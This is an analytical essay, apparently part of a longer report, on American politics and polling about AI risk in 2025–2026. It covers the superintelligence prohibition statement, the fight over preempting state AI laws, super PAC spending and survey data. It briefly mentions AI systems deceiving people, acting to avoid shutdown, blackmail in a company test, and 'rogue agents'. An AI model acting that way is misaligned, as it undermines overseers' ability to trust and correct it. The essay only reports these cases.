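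The short preamble, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, lists dangers of very different severity. It begins with people becoming economically obsolete and losing power, continues with losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, and ends with risks to national security and "even potential human extinction". This range meant that people worried only about jobs could sign alongside people who expected everyone to die.

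According to its preamble, the statement aimed to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge means people hold a view and also know that others hold it. A senator who privately fears superintelligence may keep quiet to avoid looking eccentric, but might speak up after seeing that a retired admiral and several Nobel laureates agree.

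### The signatories

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had been warning about AI since 2023, so their signatures were less newsworthy than those of the people who joined them. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, both conservative broadcasters, signed the same statement as Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, also lists Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Bush and Obama, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry before Hinton, a Nobel laureate.

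Several faith leaders signed too, including Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* singles out Moore as one of President Trump's earliest supporters. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, by contrast, had recently dismissed the existential risk from AI. A week earlier, David Sacks, who led the White House's AI work, had attacked an Anthropic executive for warning about AI and accused the company of "fear-mongering".

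The signatories agreed on the demand more than on the reasons for it. In the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that would "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make fortunes from advertising, and said this was what companies really meant by superintelligence. His complaint is closer to the scandal over Meta's chatbots than to the preamble's definition of superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

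More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by the morning of the launch, and over 15,000 by that evening. The total was almost 65,000 by the end of October, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and 134,015 by June 2026. About half of these people signed in the first ten days, and the total is more than four times the pause letter's. The institute verified email addresses and filtered out duplicates, so most of the signatures are probably genuine. But anyone in the world could sign, and only people who already agreed had a reason to.

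### How the demand differed from those of 2023

The pause letter had called for an immediate halt of at least six months. The extinction statement called for no particular action, which made it easier for the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign. None of the three was among the signatories the institute publicized in 2025.

The new demand was more drastic than either letter's in one way, because the prohibition had no end date. But it applied only to superintelligence, which did not exist yet, so companies could keep improving ordinary AI. Mowshowitz, who signed, pointed out that the loudest critics thought superintelligence was years away. If they were right, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in the meantime.

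That reassurance weakened in 2026, because a ban on superintelligence looks more like a pause as companies get closer to building it. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that by September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was saying the company's newest model might qualify as AGI.

### The poll released with it

The institute also released a poll of 2,000 American adults by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 points and dates the online interviews to September 29 through October 5, before the statement appeared. The table shows how respondents thought companies should proceed with "superhuman AI". The 11 and 4 percent figures were calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

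| View of superhuman AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous, in the pollster's classification | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Other or not sure | about 4% |

The institute added the first two rows and reported that 64 percent opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. That fairly summarizes the 34 percent but understates the opposition of the 30 percent who said never, an answer that didn't mention scientific agreement. Neither answer mentioned a legal prohibition or public buy-in, so the poll did not measure support for the statement itself.

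Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone except the 5 percent who wanted superintelligence as quickly as possible, so it includes people who were unsure and the 11 percent who were content to leave the matter to normal business processes. The press release also described the 5 percent as supporters of the status quo, although that description fits the 11 percent at least as well.

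Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI that included planning that could "outmaneuver human organizations" and mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". They also rated a list of benefits and risks, one of which was human extinction. If these ratings came before the main question, as they do in the published results, people had just been thinking about extinction when they answered it. But the exercise wasn't completely one-sided, since the list also included benefits, and 67 percent called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to go ahead.

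Some answers suggest that people were confused. For example, 23 percent rated the potential extinction of humanity as a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. They may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, or they may have misread the double negative. People also rated several policies separately and sometimes backed incompatible ones. Among those who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52 percent supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both. This is a reason to be cautious about the finding that 73 percent of all respondents wanted slow, heavily regulated development.

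The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. On Bryson Gillette's quiz about what AI can do, 72 percent of high scorers opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 percent of low scorers. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured whether someone already considered AI dangerous. People who called themselves experts were more willing to let technology companies decide.

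### What other pollsters found

The institute paid for a poll that supported its campaign. The institute also encouraged independent researchers to run more polls. No independent pollster appears to have asked Americans about the statement's exact demand, but several have asked related questions.

Other advocates found similar majorities before the statement. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 63 percent of Americans wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence (*A recent poll reveals that 63% of Americans believe AI regulation should actively prevent superintelligent AI*). In January 2025 the campaign group ControlAI commissioned a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, and 60 percent favored banning "smarter-than-human" models (Slashdot, *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*). Support was 13 points higher, at 73 percent, for a more softly worded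 proposal to halt the "quick development" of superintelligence (ControlAI, *2025 Poll Results*, 2025).

News organizations have mostly asked about the speed of AI development. In May 2025, 77 percent of Americans wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). That December, Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to a rapid one meant to stay ahead of countries like China. In October 2026, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

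Support for an outright ban looks weaker when people can choose a milder option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a majority of likely voters preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either a ban or a free-for-all. These results are consistent with the Bryson Gillette poll, where more people chose "only after confirming" than "never". Americans seem to want proof of safety first, and whether they call that a prohibition depends on the question.

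### Objections and replies

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the statement counterproductive and later debated Tegmark. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball argued that a law banning superintelligence would have to define it, and that under any definition the law would also forbid useful systems. He imagined an AI that had solved the open problems of mathematics, outdid everyone at coding and legal reasoning, and sped up AI research. He expected something like it by about 2030 and thought it could exist without threatening anyone.

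Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. He said a regulator could list the harms society won't accept and leave each company to show independent experts that its system would not cause them. He compared this to nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building.

This answers the objection about definitions but changes the proposal. As Ball noticed, Tegmark was now describing a licensing system, in which experts would decide whether to approve a superintelligence. Public buy-in, one of the statement's two conditions, would have no obvious role. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, had similarly said in the press release that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", although the statement calls for a prohibition.

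Ball also doubted that a licensing regulator would limit itself to preventing catastrophes. He thought industries and workers threatened by AI would press it to block models that eliminate jobs, and that they would succeed. His prediction is realistic, given how many Americans expect AI to destroy jobs, though not everyone would consider that outcome a drawback.

Ball's most difficult objection concerns the first condition. He argued that someone has to build at least large parts of superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. Under a prohibition, only an approved group could do so, which would create a monopoly or perhaps a "global governmental cartel". He told critics that he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said never. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, who signed the statement, was surprised because he had assumed the conditions were there to win over people like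 Ball.

Scott Alexander defended the statement's vagueness, arguing that people can first establish that they care about something and then work out a plan. Tegmark gave the example of child labor, which campaigners wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that child labor laws are far easier to enforce. Another supporter argued that governments already ban unsafe technologies without giving one body all the power. The supporters have good replies to the charge that a ban must lead to tyranny, but they don't explain how scientists would reach a consensus about a machine that nobody is allowed to build. Experiments on weaker models might be enough, but Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt that the results applied to superintelligence.

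The second condition, strong buy-in, is also vague because the statement sets no threshold for it. If the 30 percent who told Bryson Gillette "never" meant it, support could not exceed 70 percent even if safety were perfectly demonstrated.

The statement has no means of enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), published the next month, describes how governments could carry out such a prohibition, potentially for decades. It acknowledges that inspections could leak secrets and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. Ball doubted that rival countries would cooperate at all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that they might, out of self-interest, if they think losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning. On that account, governments' beliefs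 about the danger matter as much as the danger itself, so public statements can serve a purpose even without a plan.

### Successors in 2026

The Future of Life Institute started a multimillion-dollar advertising and lobbying campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. In June, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

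The July letter by AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, requested only the tools for a slowdown, in case the world needed one. Unlike the 2025 statement, it did not call for a prohibition or give the public a veto. This narrower request attracted signatories that the 2025 statement lacked, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, though only for "some point in the future", in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the letter helped establish common knowledge, which was also the aim of the 2025 preamble. But the letter mainly warned that AI would soon automate AI research, which its signatories could see happening at work.

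In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further than the statement. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) announced legislation that would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules, and imprison violators for up to 20 years. Within a week, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported wide support for the bill.

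Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports Ball's warning about definitions. It counts any system as superintelligent if the system can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. An AI that only matches people at many tasks is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and a court might decide that some models already on sale meet this definition.

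### Whether the statement raised concern

The evidence suggests that the statement mostly displayed concern that already existed. The 64 percent in its poll can't be an effect of the statement, because the interviews ended more than two weeks before the launch. Polls from earlier in 2025 had already found large majorities for caution, and Balara's poll two months after the launch found about the same. YouGov's measure of concern about extinction barely moved between June 2025 and April 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a September 2026 Bryson Gillette poll in which 58 percent of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That poll asked a different question of a different population, so its figure can't show a rise or a fall from 64 percent.

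The statement may have done more to change who was willing to voice the concern. Tegmark told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2025), that the argument used to be "the nerds versus the nerds" and that criticism had now "gone very mainstream". He had an interest in saying so, but few earlier documents about AI had put Bannon and Rice on the same side. Even so, no prominent American politician proposed an outright ban for more than ten months, and when Sanders did, he justified it by citing that summer's rogue agents and the companies' own admissions.

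## Attempts to stop states from regulating AI

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Congress can therefore stop states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject, which is called preemption, and it often sets national rules instead. On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a tax and spending bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years and set no national rules to replace them.

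Hardly anyone noticed the clause at first. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said in June that she hadn't known about it and would have voted no if she had. Over the rest of the year, Republican leaders and the White House kept trying to override the states. Their attempts united people worried about children, jobs, scams or human extinction in opposition.

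### The Senate's 99–1 vote

Senate Republicans planned to pass the bill through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to provisions affecting the federal budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore made the ban a condition of receiving federal money. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes a version that applied the condition to $500 million in new broadband funding. Divided evenly, that is $10 million a state, which a large state could afford to refuse. But opponents feared that the wording also put the program's existing $42 billion at risk.

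Opponents of the ban included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws, including some on child safety. The exemptions covered only laws that did not unduly burden AI, and companies could have disputed in court whether a law met that condition. According to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", referring to the law that largely protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

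Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban altogether. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so (EPIC, *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium*, 2025).

The 99-1 vote makes opposition to the ban look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban, and once the compromise had failed, the ban's supporters had little to gain from voting for it when it was going to lose. The ban was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

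### What the opponents wanted to protect

Blackburn's main concerns were children and artists. When she dropped the compromise, she warned that it could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 against using AI to imitate musicians' voices without permission. Tennessee would have risked federal money if it enforced its laws on deepfakes and AI in education, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

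The attorneys general concentrated on consumer protection issues, including scam calls, sexually explicit deepfakes and software that helps landlords set rents. They enforce state laws, so they were also defending their own powers. Cantwell similarly said after the vote that Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).

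Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon were more concerned about what powerful companies would do to workers. Hawley opposed preemption throughout the year. In November, he and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed making companies report layoffs caused by AI. Bannon had already predicted that AI job losses would be a major issue in 2028, and guests on his podcast urged listeners to call their senators about the ban.

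AI safety groups feared losing the only binding American rules on catastrophic risk, which were coming from the states. According to the Future of Life Institute, California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires AI companies to disclose their safety protocols, creates a way to report critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. The proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation would have blocked it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also opposed the ban. He opened a June essay for *The New York Times* with his company's blackmail test and called a ten-year freeze too blunt.

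These opponents would have struggled to agree on an AI law. Many conservatives dislike Colorado's law against discrimination by algorithms, and SB 53 does not help country singers. But to defeat preemption, they only had to agree that states should be allowed to act, even if they hoped for different state laws.

### The case for a single national rule

Supporters of preemption worried about the number of state laws. By Reason's count, nearly 100 were in force in July 2025 and nearly 1,000 more were pending. A company usually offers the same AI model across the country, so it has to satisfy every state, and one large state can in effect set the rules for the rest. Trump argued in his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate business beyond the state's borders.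 He also claimed that Colorado's law might force models to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently.

They also argued that differing rules hurt small companies most. If each state's law cost a company $100,000 a year in lawyers and paperwork, twenty laws would cost it $2 million a year. That would be negligible for Google but a fifth of the budget of a startup that spends $10 million a year. Finally, supporters said the United States was racing China and could not risk slowing its companies down.

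The complaint about conflicting rules is the most convincing, and many opponents accepted part of it, including Cantwell, who wanted a national framework. The main dispute was whether states should have to stop regulating AI before Congress had agreed on one. Opponents suspected that if states stopped first, companies would have no reason to accept national rules.

The concern for startups is reasonable but doesn't require preemption, because a state can exempt small companies. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The count of state laws also overstates the burden, since many deal with subjects such as political deepfakes and require little of most companies. The argument about China holds only if state laws noticeably slow the leading laboratories, and there was little evidence of that in 2025. A year later, the heads of several of those laboratories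 were calling for slower progress.

### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, House leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Trump publicly called for one federal standard. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose preemption, and several prominent Republicans objected too. In early December, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that preemption would not go into the bill.

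Trump signed his executive order on December 11. A president can't cancel state laws, so the order relied on lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. The attorney general had to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to some of the remaining broadband funds. Other agencies were to consider withholding grants from states unless those states agreed not to enforce such laws.

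The order also seemed designed to win over part of the opposition. Trump wrote that a national framework should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities, which closely matches Blackburn's list of kids, creators and conservatives. He directed his advisers to draft a law that would override state AI laws except those on child safety, data centers and the government's own use of AI. He did not exempt laws about jobs or catastrophic risk.

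These exemptions applied only to the proposed law, so the task force could still sue over a state's child-safety law. Despite the order, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, later that month.

### Whether the fight raised concern

Four months after the order, YouGov asked 1,099 American adults for their view of "the federal government blocking states from passing their own laws" on AI. 31 percent were in favor, 40 percent were against and 30 percent were not sure. The opponents' nine-point lead is slightly larger than sampling error would plausibly produce, but far narrower than the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws.

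In the same poll, 75 percent wanted more regulation of AI and 4 percent wanted less. Many people who wanted stricter rules were therefore unsure about preemption or in favor of it. They may have hoped for strong national rules, since the question didn't specify whether the federal government would replace the state laws with anything. The Future of Life Institute cited a 2025 poll in which nearly 70 percent of voters, including 70 percent of Republicans, considered oversight of AI companies extremely or very important. That result shows why politicians from both parties could safely oppose the technology companies, but it doesn't show that voters cared which level of government oversaw AI.

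The fight probably did little to make the public more worried about AI. Most of the rise that YouGov recorded in 2025 came before the Senate vote. The House had voted in May, but the clause probably alarmed few voters then, since even a member of Congress had missed it.

The fight organized concern that already existed. Groups that had been campaigning on separate problems now had the same opponents and needed to win the same votes, and they learned that they could defeat the industry's top priority in a Republican Congress. The cooperation also lasted. In September 2026, *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) still described the "strange bedfellows" that the backlash had created.

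### The campaign groups

In August 2025, weeks after the Senate vote, the industry's supporters organized too, launching Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. It started with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The network wanted light regulation under one national law that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million.

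A rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and supported candidates from both parties. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, aimed to make the industry's money a liability for the candidates who benefited from it.

The networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. If Leading the Future aimed to deter politicians from regulating AI, it succeeded only partly at best.

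The table gives each group's record in the general election that November, from Gage's account.

| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Its Democrats won; four of its five Republicans in notable races lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | All six candidates it opposed lost |

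The groups that wanted more regulation did much better, but they also spent more, $44.4 million against $27.9 million. Party explains these results at least as well as AI does. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and nearly all the candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. Public First allows the best comparison because it backed candidates from both parties with the same aim. The Democrats it backed won, while most of the Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future beat a Republican supported by Public First.

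The industry's wins are no better evidence of its influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, notes that super PACs can improve their records by backing candidates who were always going to win. By October, OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### AI as an issue in the midterms

Very few voters ranked AI first in polls from the last weeks of the campaign, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) collected in *Was this the AI election?* In a *New York Times*/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centers as the issue that mattered most to their vote, while 22 percent named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent chose AI as the most important problem facing the country.

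Candidates evidently thought the subject mattered more than that. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising spending, ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about holding technology companies accountable in 136 races, at an estimated cost of $60 million, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the big technology companies, included advertisements attacking them over tax breaks or political donations. Much of this spending was therefore not about the dangers of AI.

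The polls and the advertising are compatible, because a voter who names the cost of living as the top issue may still respond to an advertisement blaming data centers for electricity bills. Hashim and colleagues concluded that AI contributed to broader worries about corruption, jobs and bills, and that no candidate could credibly claim to have won or lost because of it. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* instead attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to growing anxiety about AI. But Democrats also won in places where AI was barely an issue.

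The election did more to change the debate over preemption than to show what the public thought. Before the election, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan had proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set federal rules for advanced AI and override some state laws. Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the new Congress would pass a stricter bill in early 2027, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption, though Trump would still have to sign it. Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party could not wait until 2028.

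Writing national rules will be harder for the alliance than blocking a ban was, because its members will have to decide which state laws to give up and what to demand in return. Irwin, Hashim and Ford expect this to divide even the Democrats, who won "in huge numbers, but with little consensus" (*Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026).

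## Whether catastrophic or everyday worries drove the rise

The alliance against preemption included people worried about children, jobs and human extinction, so its success doesn't show which of these worries made Americans more negative about AI in 2025. There are three main explanations for this shift.

The everyday explanation is that people reacted to harms they could see or easily imagine, and that extinction was too remote to matter much. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want campaigners to talk about jobs and children, come closest to this view. Jain is also close, since he thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they feel AI's effects themselves.

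One explanation is that fear of losing control of AI faded after 2023 and then returned independently of everyday worries. Few people argue this outright. MIRI came closest when it reported in December 2025 that strangers seemed much more aware of rogue superintelligence.

The distrust explanation is that both kinds of worry come from a general unease about AI and the companies that make it. Jamie Elsey and David Moss of Rethink Priorities suspect that people have "a broad tendency to be concerned about multiple AI risks". Civiqs describes a public trust problem that goes beyond any single company or use of AI. The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that one worry about AI rarely displaces another.

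If everyday worries drove the rise in concern, they should have grown most. If catastrophic worries drove it, fear of extinction should have grown even where other worries did not. If distrust drove it, both kinds of worry should have grown along with distrust.

### The reasons people give

In June 2025, 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks for society as high or very high. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) asked 1,515 people, about half of this group, to give their main reason in their own words. Some gave more than one.

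| Reason for rating AI's risks as high | Share |
|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% |
| Information becomes less accurate | 18% |
| People may not control AI | 17% |
| People will use AI for scams, hacking and other bad purposes | 11% |
| Job loss | 9% |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% |
| Safety, privacy or cybersecurity | 5% |
| Harm to the environment | 2% |
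| No answer | 16% |

Only the answers about control are clearly related to catastrophic risk, and not all of them are. About half mentioned AI taking over, and the rest a lack of control over it. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, quote a man in his sixties who expected society to be "too slow to regulate and control AI". He could have had anything in mind from deepfakes to extinction. If 9 percent of this group feared a takeover, that is about 5 percent of all adults:

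0.57 × 0.09 ≈ 0.05

These answers favor the everyday explanation, but the everyday worries it usually emphasizes were not the most common. The most common complaint, from 22 percent, was that AI makes people dependent, lazy or less able to think. One teacher wrote that AI was slowly taking over children's curiosity and critical thinking. People can notice this at school or work without hearing about a lawsuit or reading a book. Job loss was no more common an answer than AI taking over, although Pew began interviewing less than two weeks after Dario Amodei's widely reported forecast about office jobs. Hardly anyone mentioned the environment, and Pew's categories include nothing specific to electricity bills or teenagers' suicides.

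In Britain, the most common worry about AI depended on how answers were counted. When YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask people in the United Kingdom about AI, 32 percent raised misuse and online harms, and 26 percent raised ethics, fairness and social impact. But ethics came up more often in total, because people who raised it returned to it more. Some answers also combined everyday and catastrophic worries. A man who complained about manipulated news and social media concluded, "It will all end in chaos."

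Open-ended questions avoid suggesting a danger to respondents, but the answers can't explain a rise in concern. Pew collected its answers in a single month, and many respondents may have considered AI dangerous for years. Asking for the main reason also leaves out secondary ones. Someone who wrote about lazy thinking in June 2025 might also have been newly afraid of extinction.

### The worries that grew

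In YouGov's April 2026 poll, far more Americans were very concerned about deepfakes or lost jobs than about AI ending the human race. The most common worries were not necessarily the ones that grew, so this ranking alone doesn't establish that everyday worries drove the rise, though it is often the main evidence for that explanation.

YouGov had asked about the same effects in March 2025, so the two polls can be compared. The averages in the table cover all 15 effects on YouGov's list but not extinction, which was a separate question.

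| Possible effect of AI | Very concerned, March 2025 | Very concerned, April 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned, March 2025 | Very or somewhat concerned, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 58% | 63% | 85% | 81% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 47% | 57% | 79% | 80% |
| Worse mental health | 33% | 43% | 65% | 72% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 48% | 45% | 77% | 76% |
| Average of the 15 listed effects | 45% | 49% | 76% | 75% |
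| End of the human race | 14% | 18% | 37% | 45% |

The share of people very concerned about extinction rose by 4 points, the same as the average for the listed effects. The share at least somewhat concerned rose by 8 points for extinction but did not rise for the average listed effect. Everyday worries seem to have intensified among people who already had them, while fear of extinction also spread to new people.

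This is better evidence for the catastrophic explanation than the ranking suggests, but it has limits. About three-quarters of Americans were already concerned about the typical everyday effect in March 2025, which left less room for an increase. In 2026 each person saw only ten of the 15 effects, so a change in one of them has a margin of error of about 6 points. The 8-point rise for extinction is larger than its own margin of about 5.5 points. But in the published 2026 questionnaire, the extinction question comes right after one about AI systems deciding when to use deadly force, which may have put people in a grim mood. In 2025 it followed a question about lost jobs.

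Fear of extinction returned to about the level of April 2023, when YouGov found 19 percent very concerned.

The catastrophic explanation fits less well with what people expected of AI. The share of Americans who thought AI was already more intelligent than people, or was at least somewhat likely to become so, fell from 60 percent in March 2025 to 54 percent in April 2026. The drop is barely outside the margin of error, but the share should have risen if the arguments in *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had persuaded many people. Some people may instead have come to dislike AI more and then answered every question about it more pessimistically, including the one about extinction.

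Concern about mental health, one of the everyday worries, rose on both measures between a poll taken before the Raine family's lawsuit and one taken after it. This rise is the clearest sign in national polling that the chatbot suicides may have affected opinion. However, YouGov's question didn't mention chatbots or teenagers, so some respondents may have been thinking of loneliness or stress.

Worry about jobs did not rise between the two YouGov polls, but it did rise in some other surveys, most of them later. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose 7 points in a year, to 27 percent.

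Comparisons of everyday and catastrophic worries also depend on how the poll questions are worded. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on June 1, 2026, 22 percent of Americans agreed that AI is an existential threat and 50 percent disagreed. The share who agreed was about half the share who had said they were concerned about extinction two months earlier. Another YouGov survey that year asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41 percent were concerned. Some people who worry about AI may fear modern technology in general, though other respondents were probably thinking of nuclear weapons.

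### What people treat as a priority

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had seen no increase in how often Americans named AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polling (Gallup, 2026). That October, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

This seems to count against both kinds of worry, but more against the catastrophic kind. Someone who expects AI to take their job may tell Gallup that the biggest problem is unemployment, and someone angry about a data center may say the cost of living. A person who expects AI to kill everyone has no other issue to name. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives an example of how such answers can conceal everyday worries about AI. One survey it cites found that living costs ranked far ahead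 of AI, while another found that 72 percent opposed an AI data center in their community.

The poll that Jain reported in June 2026 allows a more direct test. Of the 27 percent of voters who thought extinction from AI likely, all but about 2 points left AI out of their top two issues. Since 6 percent of all voters made AI a priority, about 4 percent did so without thinking extinction likely:

share prioritizing AI among those who think extinction likely = 2 / 27 ≈ 7 percent

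share prioritizing AI among everyone else = 4 / 73 ≈ 5 percent

The published figures are rounded, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or zero. Either way, believing that AI will probably end humanity made little difference to whether voters prioritized AI, and most voters who did had some other reason.

Jain's poll offers some support for the idea that people act on AI once they can see it. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but they didn't oppose a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but the extent of the damage to Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it. On this view, AI ranks low because people haven't yet felt its effects, and that could change within weeks.

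How people rank AI among the country's problems is a poor guide to the rise in concern, though. Negative expectations about AI rose 13 points in YouGov's polls during a period when hardly anyone named it as the country's top problem.

### Experiments with headlines

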